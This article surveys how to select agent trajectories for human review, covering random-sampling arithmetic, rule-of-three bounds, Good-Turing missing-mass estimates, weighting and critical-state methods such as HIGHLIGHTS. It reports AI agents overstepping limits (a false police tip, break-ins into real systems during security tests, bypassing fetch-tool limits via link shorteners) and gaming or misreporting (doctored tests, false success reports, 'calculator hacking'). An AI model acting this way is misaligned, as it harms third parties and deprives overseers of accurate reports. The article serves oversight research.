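# Choosing which trajectories to show human overseers of sequential decision agents

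## What reviewers are shown and what the choice is for

A sequential decision agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Examples include the program that drives an autonomous car and a language model that repairs software by running commands and editing files. The people responsible for an agent read records of its runs, called trajectories, to learn how it behaves and where it goes wrong. They can rarely read more than a small fraction of these records, so somebody has to choose which ones, either at random or by a more sophisticated rule. That choice determines much of what they learn.

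An agent's failure can go unnoticed for months, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website late on July 18. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions barred logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit submitting a form. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable and said that the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

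Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four categories of unintended behavior: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the tip. The ten weeks are more interesting. Anthropic could quote the tip word for word, so a record of the run presumably existed the whole time. The failure also depended on the page. Most web pages give an agent no way to mislead a murder inquiry, so a reviewer could have read many records from the same exercise and seen nothing worse than a clumsy search.

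### Agents, policies and trajectories

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. Take a driving agent that learns in a simulator. At each moment $t$ there is a *state* $s_t$: the position and speed of the car, the other traffic, the color of the lights. The agent picks an *action* $a_t$, such as braking or turning the wheel. The simulator returns a *reward* $r_t$, a number that might be slightly positive for each meter of progress and hugely negative for a collision, and moves on to the next state. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and it may involve chance. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from some *start condition* $s_0$, and the *trajectory* is the record of that run:

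$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T).$$

Many such agents also keep an estimate of how good each action is. The quantity they estimate is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i r_{t+i} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent's estimate is the *Q-value*. On an empty road the Q-values for braking and for holding speed might be 94 and 95. Behind a stopped truck they might be 40 and −600. These are the agent's own figures, of course, and a badly trained agent can be confidently wrong about the truck.

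A coding agent fits the same scheme less neatly. Its start condition is a task, such as "the tests fail, please fix the program", and a folder of code. Its actions are commands, edits and messages. The full state is everything on the machine, most of which the agent never sees, so the trajectory instead holds *observations*, the text returned after each command. The policy is the language model plus its *harness*, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. There may be a reward during training, such as one point if the tests pass, but a language model ordinarily produces probabilities for the next piece of text, so there are no Q-values to look up. A selection method that uses the car's Q-values therefore needs a substitute for them when applied to the coding agent.

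Suppose that in dozens of unrelated projects, the coding agent fails to repair the program and instead edits the tests until they pass. These failures share a single *failure mode*, a kind of failure with a common cause or pattern. This one is an instance of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the task. It is a *hidden* failure mode as long as the overseers do not know of it and the average score does not show it. Here the average goes up, because every doctored test counts as a success.

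### How much there is to read

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 trajectories of language-model agents from 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that release them publicly. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 57,600 hours, or close to 29 years of full-time work. For closer analysis, the researchers sampled 27,803 trajectories, which contain 947,383 steps, or about 34 each. A step is one call to the model with its reasoning, message and commands, plus whatever came back. The researchers had another language model label the steps, and they were measuring personality-like traits rather than looking for failures.

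A company can have far more transcripts to review. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. To check for more, it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full time would need nearly 770 years to read the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 69 million scanned. The scan looked only for break-ins, and nineteen days after publishing the result, Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip.

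### The selection problem

Write the pool of trajectories as $D = \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\}$. An item for review is a triple $x = (i, t, l)$, meaning the $l$ steps of trajectory $\tau_i$ that begin at step $t$; if $l$ is the full length, the item is the whole trajectory. Reading item $x$ costs $c(x)$, in hours or simply as one unit. A *selection method* picks a set $S$ of $k$ items, often in a definite order, so as to

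$$\text{maximize } U(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in S} c(x) \le B,$$

where $B$ is the *review budget* and $U(S)$ is the worth of what the reviewers learn.

Choosing a set is hard for two reasons. First, the worth of a set is not the sum of the worth of its items, because a second example of the doctored tests adds little to the first. A method that scores every trajectory separately and takes the top $k$ may well show the reviewer the same problem $k$ times. Second, nobody knows $U$ beforehand, because the reviewer has to read a trajectory to find out whether it contains a failure, so every method uses a signal that is easier to obtain, or none. The main methods are random sampling, picking *critical states* (states where the choice of action greatly changes the outcome), summarizing the policy, contrasting agents, ranking logs by warning signs, answering reviewers' queries,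 and searching for failures.

The choice of segment length $l$ also involves a tradeoff. If a typical trajectory has 34 steps, five-step segments let a reviewer sample nearly seven times as many runs for the same amount of reading. But the step in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its form would look harmless to someone who had not seen what the page was for. Context does not always help, at least when the reader is a language model. In one of its break-in cases, Anthropic took the outputs that Claude Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them one at a time, without the preceding transcript, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the original had been in the middle of its run, where it kept reasoning that everything was simulated. This test does not show whether long transcripts mislead human readers in the same way, but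 they might.

### Reading the log or running the agent again

So far the pool has been a given. If the overseers still have the agent, they can also make new trajectories, by choosing a start condition and letting the policy run. The probability of getting a particular trajectory is then

$$p(\tau \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $P$ describes how the environment responds. The overseers control $s_0$ and leave the rest to the agent and its surroundings. A log, by contrast, contains only the start conditions that happened to come up.

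The difference can be enormous. After its break-ins, Anthropic admitted that it had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models roughly 30 percent. These rates are consistent with the figure of seven runs in 481 million, because it was mostly the start condition that was rare. For the same reason, the 80 percent figure does not estimate how often the model does harm in ordinary use, and Anthropic is cautious about how far results from a simulation carry over.

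A start condition can also be a point partway through an old run. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new trajectories, which a reviewer with only the original log would not have seen.

New rollouts take computing time, and some also do harm. All four break-ins happened during evaluations, in rollouts that somebody had set up to learn about the model.

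### Three aims

Which runs make a good selection depends on what the overseers want to know. Suppose we have 10,000 runs of a coding agent. In 500 of them the agent gives up and says so, which is a known problem. In 5 it deletes files it should not have touched, and nobody knows this happens. The overseers can review 100 runs.

If the aim is to find unknown failure modes, the reviewers want just one of those five runs among their hundred, so that they can use the other 99 to look for something else. They don't need a representative sample. Anthropic's four categories of unintended action came from this kind of work. They describe things Claude does, but the list alone doesn't show how often it does any of them.

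To *estimate a failure rate*, reviewers should see a hundred runs that resemble the 10,000. If they read the hundred most suspicious runs and confirm 60 failures, they cannot report a failure rate of 60 percent. They know only that at least 60 of the 10,000 runs failed, or 0.6 percent, when the true rate is just over 5 percent.

The third aim is to *help a person predict the agent*, or decide whether to deploy it. Someone about to hand the agent a project needs to know what it usually does and when it does something else. A hundred disasters would give that person a badly distorted picture, while a hundred random runs would mostly repeat the routine and, about 19 times in 20, include none of the deletions. The best mix lies somewhere in between, depending on the person and the decision. Someone approving the agent for a low-stakes job may need little more than a sense of its habits, but if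 the job involves access to customers' files, the five deletions could outweigh everything else.

### How to compare selection methods

Researchers compare methods by several measures, which do not all serve the same aim. In this table, a *label* is a reviewer's verdict on one item.

| Measure | How to compute it | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Rank to first hit | Position, in the order of reading, of the first confirmed failure | Finding failure modes |
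| Share of useful items per label | Items the reviewer judges useful, divided by items labeled | Finding failures, new or familiar |
| Distinct failure modes per budget | Number of different failure modes confirmed when the budget runs out | Finding failure modes |
| Accuracy in picking the better agent | How often people who have seen selections from two agents name the one that really performs better | Deciding on deployment |
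| Accuracy in predicting actions | How often people correctly say what the agent will do in new states | Predicting the agent |

The top three measures can disagree. Suppose two methods each show a reviewer ten trajectories. With method A, the reviewer confirms failures at positions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, all of them doctored tests. With method B, the reviewer confirms a doctored test at position 4, a deleted file at 7 and a false report of success at 10. Method A has the better rank to first hit (2 against 4) and the better share of useful items (50 percent against 30), but it reveals only one failure mode, while B reveals three. If the overseers already knew about the doctored tests, they learn nothing new from A. The count of distinct modes is the measure closest to the aim of finding hidden failure modes, but it depends on how the person counting groups the failures. Someone who draws finer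 distinctions will count more modes.

The last two measures test people's understanding, and their scores need to be compared with chance, which is 50 percent for choosing between two agents and 25 percent for choosing among four equally likely actions. A high score in predicting actions can also make a selection look better than it is. Someone who correctly predicts what the car will do in 99 of 100 states scores 99 percent, even if the one they get wrong is the left turn across traffic, where misunderstanding the car is dangerous.

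None of the five measures is designed to assess an estimate of a failure rate. The natural way to assess one is by how far it tends to be from the true rate. The share of useful items is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the items are a random sample and "useful" means "failed". If items are read in another order, the share mostly reflects how good the method is at finding failures.

Measures computed only on the reviewed items also cannot show what the selection method missed. Anthropic's initial search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and it used an AI agent to search them quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic noticed them only in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth incident,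 which was by then seven months old. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by planting failures or labeling the whole pool in advance, but overseers of a deployed agent can seldom do either.

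## Random sampling and what it can miss

When reviewers draw trajectories at random, they can work out how likely they are to have missed a failure mode of a given frequency, even one that nobody has thought of. Suppose the failure mode appears in a share $p$ of all trajectories. A single random trajectory is free of it with probability $1-p$, so if the draws are independent, $n$ of them are all free of it with probability

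$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 1 percent of trajectories, the probability that a random sample of 100 contains no example of it is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Samples of this size contain one such failure on average, but some contain two or three, which leaves others with none.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, reviewers need $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, which means

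$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Frequency of the failure | Chance of missing it in 100 reviews | In 300 | In 3,000 | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% | 2,995 |
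| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% | 29,956 |

Most human reviewers could not watch as many episodes as the bottom rows require, and some agents fail even less often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe a simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes. They calculated that testing it by random sampling would take more episodes than training it did.

The independence assumption slightly overstates the number of reviews needed for a finite log, because nobody reads the same trajectory twice. For the 5 file deletions among 10,000 runs of the coding agent, the rule gives 6,000 reviews. The exact calculation for draws without repeats gives about 4,500, which is still 45 percent of the log.

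Drug-safety researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. If none of $n$ patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is about $3/n$. So 300 trajectories without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent. The medical literature first discussed this $3/n$ rule, called the "rule of three," in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone reporting zero events should say how thoroughly they looked. A reviewer who recognizes a failure only half the time needs twice as many trajectories, 598 instead of 299 for a failure that occurs in 1 percent of them.

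### Several failure modes

An agent usually has more than one way to fail. If failure mode $j$ appears with frequency $p_j$, the expected number of modes that $n$ reviews miss is $\sum_j (1-p_j)^n$. With three modes at 5, 1 and 0.1 percent, 299 reviews will almost certainly find the most common one and have a 95 percent chance of finding the next, but only a 26 percent chance of finding the rarest. Rare modes account for most of the sum, so they largely determine how many reviews are needed. Adding more modes of the same frequency increases that number much less. For a 95 percent chance of seeing all of ten modes that each appear in 1 percent of trajectories, 528 reviews are enough, compared with 299 for one such mode.

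Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI applied this reasoning to the company's chatbot in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). To test a model before release, they draw user messages uniformly from the previous model's real traffic, keep each conversation up to that point, and let the new model write the next reply. They also set out in advance what an audit of the released model, GPT-5.4, could rule out. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehavior and that their automated audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. If the audit found no new kind in about 700,000 sampled replies, they could say with 95 percent confidence that none occurred in 0.00286 percent of replies or more, about one in 35,000. The audit found no new kind.

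The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower, but it covers a single failure mode and applies only if the audit notices a mode that occurs once. The assumption that ten occurrences are enough for the audit to notice a mode is the weak point, because the main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a single earlier misbehavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that behavior was fairly common.

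### Estimating what remains unseen

All these calculations start from an assumed frequency. There is also a way to estimate from the sample itself how much remains to be found. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The quantity they estimated is the *missing mass*, here the probability that the next random trajectory shows a failure mode that the reviewers have not yet seen. The *Good-Turing estimate* of it is

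$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of modes seen exactly once in $n$ trajectories.

Suppose reviewers read 200 random trajectories of the coding agent. They find doctored tests in 12, false reports of success in 6, deleted files in 2, and four other failure modes once each. Dividing the four modes seen only once by the 200 trajectories gives an estimated 2 percent chance that the next random trajectory will show a new failure mode.

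The number of modes seen exactly once in $n$ trajectories can be used to estimate the probability that the next trajectory shows a new mode. A mode of frequency $p_j$ is absent from the first $n$ trajectories and appears in the next one with probability $p_j(1-p_j)^n$. It appears exactly once among the first $n$ with probability $n p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Dividing the second expression by $n$ gives the first, except for a factor of $1-p_j$, which is close to 1 for rare modes. Summing over all modes, the probability of seeing a new mode next is therefore approximately the expected number of modes seen exactly once, divided by $n$.

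With small samples the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error for $n$ trajectories is at most $1/n + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/n}$. At 95 percent confidence, this bound is 36 percentage points for 200 trajectories, which is too wide to be useful, and 5 points for 10,000. The typical error is smaller than this worst-case bound, but a reviewer still can't conclude that no modes remain unseen just because none appears exactly once in the sample.

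A single agent trajectory may contain more than one mode, such as a doctored test and a deleted file. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies ecologists' methods for counting undiscovered species to software bugs, uses a separate model for this case, in which one test input can belong to several species. In that model, $f_1/n$ estimates the average number of new modes in the next trajectory, which is at least as large as the chance of seeing any new mode.

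An ordinary 95 percent bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing as soon as it looks good will eventually hit a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the missing mass is below some level $u$. Each trajectory without a new failure mode multiplies the gambler's capital by $1+\lambda u$, and each one with a new mode multiplies it by $1-\lambda(1-u)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the missing mass is $u$ or more, the game is fair or unfavorable to the gambler, and the chance that the capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 5 percent. When it does grow twentyfold, the developer can stop testing with 95 percent confidence that the missing mass is below $u$.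 The full method spreads the capital over many bet sizes and starting times, because new modes appear often at the beginning.

They tested it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 categories with the help of a language model. The missing mass started at about 15 percent, the overall failure rate, and fell slowly to below 10. Certifying that it was under 10 percent took 3,045 sessions on average, partly because the categories were so narrow. At most 1,033 sessions contained failures, so the average category had fewer than two. A developer who groups failures by what would fix them might stop much sooner.

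A low missing mass can also include a very harmful failure. A missing mass of two percent could be one harmless quirk or forty different problems, one of which deletes a customer's database. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm of unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

### Estimating a failure rate

Random sampling gives an unbiased failure rate without correction, but estimating that rate precisely takes far more reading than finding a first example. YouTube uses reviewers to estimate how many videos break its rules. For that task, *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) puts the requirement at roughly 100 confirmed violations for a relative error of at most 20 percent. At a 1 percent failure rate, that means about 10,000 reviews, compared with 299 to find one failure. A reviewer who finds 3 failures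 in 300 trajectories can report a rate of 1 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

A random sample may contain no examples of a rarer failure. Liu writes that YouTube's random samples more often than not contained no violations of the rarely violated policies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with language models. With a limited number of labels, direct sampling never turned up most of the failures it was meant to measure.

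A random sample gives unbiased estimates only for the pool it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate after release was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so extra samples would not have removed it.

### Sampling by task, version or user group

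In *stratified sampling*, the overseers divide the pool into groups, or strata, and draw at random within each. Suppose 9,000 of the coding agent's 10,000 trajectories are routine bug fixes and 1,000 are database migrations, and 5 percent of the migrations go wrong in a way that bug fixes never do. A simple random sample of 200 contains about 20 migrations and misses the problem about 37 percent of the time. If the overseers instead draw 100 trajectories of each kind, they miss it 0.6 percent of the time.

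Stratifying means the overseers review fewer bug fixes, 100 instead of the 180 or so in the simple random sample. Their chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 percent of bug fixes therefore rises from 16 to 37 percent. Stratifying helps them find a hidden failure mode when they have guessed correctly that failures cluster by task, or by whatever they used to form the groups.

A new version of the agent that handles 2 percent of the traffic is an obvious candidate for its own stratum, and so is a small group of users with unusual needs. But too many strata leave too few reviews in each. Ten tasks crossed with four versions make 40 strata, so 200 reviews allow only five per stratum. If a failure occurs in 5 percent of a stratum's trajectories, five reviews would miss it 77 percent of the time. Liu cites advice from the survey literature to use no more than six or seven strata.

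### Recovering a rate from a targeted sample

If reviewers sample some groups of trajectories at a higher rate than others, they can't estimate the overall failure rate by simply pooling the results. Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 trajectories as suspicious. Reviewers read 100 random flagged trajectories and find 20 failures, then read 100 random unflagged ones and find 1. Pooling gives 21 failures in 200, or 10.5 percent, which is far too high because flagged trajectories make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the total.

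The remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*. Each flagged trajectory had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 trajectories. Each unflagged one had a 1 in 90 chance and stands for 90:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{20 \times 10 + 1 \times 90}{10{,}000} = 2.9\%,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that trajectory $i$ enters the sample $S$. The estimate is unbiased because a trajectory that gets in with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts $1/\pi_i$ times counts once on average.

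The estimate depends heavily on the one unflagged failure, which accounts for 90 of the estimated 290 failures. The estimate would have been 2.0 percent if the reviewers had drawn no unflagged failures and 3.8 percent if they had drawn two. The ALE researchers saw an extreme case of this, in which a rare failure that appeared only once pushed a weighted estimate far above the true rate.

Liu shows that a weighted estimate is most precise when the chance of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of its probability of being bad. With failure rates of 20 percent among flagged trajectories and 1 percent among unflagged ones, the reviewers should have read about 66 flagged trajectories and 134 unflagged ones. If they had only wanted to collect failures, they would have read only flagged trajectories.

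Weighting fails if some trajectories have no chance of selection. Pinterest uses risk scores to guide the sampling for its daily estimate of what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small constant to every score so that even items with very low scores can be selected. Pinterest never uses the scores to decide whether an item breaks policy. The same weighted sample also provides separate rates by country or content age without another round of reviews.

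They also warn that mistaken labels matter most when failures are rare. If 0.1 percent of items are violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of the reported violations are false.

### What counts as one draw

The odds also depend on whether the reviewer draws whole trajectories or single actions. Suppose every trajectory has 34 steps and 1 percent of trajectories contain a single bad action. Then one action in 3,400 is bad, or about 0.03 percent. This sounds much safer than 1 percent, though both rates describe the same agent.

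Reading 100 whole trajectories takes the same number of steps as reading 3,400 scattered actions, and either method misses the failure 37 percent of the time. Scattered actions are more likely to catch a failure that lasts longer, provided one step is enough to recognize it. If the failure lasts ten consecutive steps, 3,400 scattered actions will almost certainly include one of them, while 100 whole trajectories still have a 37 percent chance of missing it. But if the failure is recognizable only in context, like the Philadelphia tip, scattered actions may never reveal it.

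Sampling actions at random also favors long trajectories. A trajectory of 340 steps is ten times as likely to contribute an action as one of 34. This helps if agents misbehave mostly in long trajectories, but it distorts any estimate of how many trajectories fail. Williams and colleagues sample single user turns and report misbehavior per 100,000 replies, so their figures don't directly give the share of conversations that include misbehavior.

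Reading from the start until time runs out is not random sampling. A reviewer who reads only the first ten steps of each trajectory has no chance of seeing a deletion at step 30, and reweighting the results cannot correct for steps that had no chance of being read. A reviewer who starts at the top of the log and runs out of time may see only Monday's tasks and last week's version of the agent. Shuffling the whole pool first solves most of this problem, because the trajectories read are then a random sample whenever the reviewer stops.

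Two habits can bias the estimated failure rate even when trajectories are reviewed in random order. One is stopping at the first failure and reporting one divided by the number of trajectories read. If the true rate is 1 percent, this estimate averages 4.7 percent. The other is leaving difficult cases unfinished. Liu notes that if bad videos take longer to verify, leaving out the pending ones makes the rate look too low, and recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing. Long trajectories could easily cause the same problem.

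### Keeping some random traces in every batch

Teams that build products on language models rarely rely on random sampling alone. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* ("trace" is another word for trajectory), Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend starting with broad exploration and relying more on warning signs as a team learns what goes wrong. In *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (2025), they suggest that a team whose random sample shows few problems should write queries that deliberately test the agent's rules. They also advise keeping some random traces in every batch, because these may reveal failure modes that the current signals miss. A classifier is biased toward problems it already recognizes, and user complaints leave out problems that users don't report.

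The random share also helps with estimation. Liu recommends mixing ordinary random draws into a targeted sample, typically as 10 to 50 percent of it. If the share is 20 percent, no item's weight can exceed five times its weight in a purely random sample, which limits how much one surprising failure can distort the estimate.

Reviewing a small random sample finds rare failures slowly. If a team reads 20 random traces a week, it has an 82 percent chance each week of missing a failure that occurs in 1 percent of traces. After 15 weeks it has read 300 traces, and the chance that it has still not seen the failure is down to 5 percent, as long as the agent has not changed during that time.

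## Showing the moments where the choice of action matters most

A random sample consists mostly of routine behavior, because most of what an agent does is routine. A car on an empty highway can speed up slightly, slow down slightly or change nothing and still arrive at about the same time. If the agent keeps Q-values, a program can use them to pick out the critical states. Reviewers can then spend their time on moments such as when a truck has stopped in the lane ahead.

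### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the difference between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The driving agent described earlier had Q-values of 94 and 95 on the empty road, so the importance of that state is 1. Behind the stopped truck, the Q-values were 40 and −600, so the importance is 640.

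The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent through simulated games (50 in the experiments) and computes the importance of each state as it comes up. It keeps a queue of at most $k$ clips, where $k$ is the review budget (5 in the experiments). Any state can enter until the queue is full. After that, a new state enters only if it is more important than the least important state in the queue, which it replaces. Each clip consists of 40 consecutive states: the important one, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. Viewers need this context because they can learn very little from a single second of driving.

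After adding a clip, the program ignores the next 50 states so that clips do not overlap. As a result, it can miss a more important state. Suppose a state of importance 30 enters the queue, and 20 steps later the agent reaches a state of importance 90. The program skips the second state, and the clip of the first ends too early to show it. A program that recorded all the games first and then sorted the states could avoid this. Amir and Amir chose a single pass because it needs less time and memory.

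A bigger problem is that the five most important states may all show the same kind of moment, such as a ghost closing in on Pac-Man. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Suppose the summary contains a ghost chase of importance 90 and a power pill of importance 30, and the agent then encounters another ghost chase of importance 85. HIGHLIGHTS would throw out the power pill to make room for the new chase. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two chases, discards the new one and keeps the power pill. This is an improvement for anyone looking for different failure modes, but it depends on how the program measures similarity, because two states can look almost the same and still lead to different failures.

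### Three ways to measure what is at stake

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, offer two other definitions. One uses the policy alone. A state is critical if the *entropy* of the agent's choice of action is below some threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s) < t.$$

Entropy is high when the agent picks among many actions almost at random and zero when it always picks the same one. Low entropy identifies critical states only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for randomness as well as success.

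Their other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > t,$$

where $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the average of the Q-values of all the actions in that state. This is the loss to expect, by the agent's own estimate, from replacing its best action with a random one. Huang and colleagues found it more reliable in practice, because an agent can earn the bonus for randomness without really varying its behavior. If the simulator treats every extreme steering command as the maximum turn, for example, the agent can choose randomly among commands that all do the same thing.

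These measures can rank states differently. Suppose a car has four actions. On a cliff road, keeping to the lane is worth 10, speeding up or slowing down is worth 9, and steering toward the edge is worth −20. Behind a stopped truck, braking is worth 10 and every other action is worth −10. The table also includes the difference between the best and second-best actions, which some later studies use. The entropy is for an agent that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

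| Measure | Cliff road (10, 9, 9, −20) | Stopped truck (10, −10, −10, −10) | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 30 | 20 | Cliff road |
| Best minus average | 8 | 15 | Stopped truck |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 20 | Stopped truck |
| Entropy (low means critical) | 0.98 | almost 0 | Stopped truck |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose the cliff road because one action there is terrible, even though the agent is very unlikely to take it. The clip would show a car staying in its lane. Behind the truck, three of the four actions lead to trouble, so a clip of that moment is a better test of whether the agent has learned to brake. But a reviewer who worries about rare disasters might want to see every place where one wrong move would be fatal.

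The best-minus-worst measure works poorly when there are many actions, because one odd Q-value can determine the result. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in a version of Pac-Man with nine actions. Some are redundant because diagonal moves turn into ordinary ones, and agents often ignore these actions and give them low Q-values. The researchers therefore used the difference between the best and second-best actions for that game, but kept best minus worst for a highway simulator with five actions. Someone has to make this choice for each new agent, and it changes which clips the reviewers see.

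Huang and colleagues deal with repetition by clustering. They run the policy for 10,000 time steps, keep the 1,000 most critical states and sort these into ten groups by how similarly the agent's neural network represents them. The viewer sees the most critical state from each group.

### Can people tell which agent is better?

Amir and Amir tested their clips with agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

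In the first experiment, 40 people compared all three pairs of agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the beginning of play. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60 percent of the time with random clips, for example, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly 78 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the comparison between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

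The opening clips were misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and one participant predicted that it would die first. A reviewer who always reads logs from the beginning could make the same mistake.

The second experiment, with 48 new participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 3.06 and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV by 5.15. The two versions differed significantly only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. For that pair, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often explained that they had seen the weakest agent get eaten, so the more varied selection had included an informative failure.

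In the second experiment, participants did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. If so, reviewers should not stop reviewing just because they feel they understand the agent.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural-network agents in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one rewarded for the ordinary game score, one only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They divided 133 participants into four groups, which saw either important or random states, with or without *saliency maps*, which are colored overlays that mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision.

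Without saliency map overlays, participants who saw important states picked the better agent 70 percent of the time, while those who saw random states did so 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Important states also helped people identify which objects in the game mattered most to each agent, with or without the overlays. The saliency maps made no significant difference. Most participants never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and some found them hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of states mattered more than the saliency maps.

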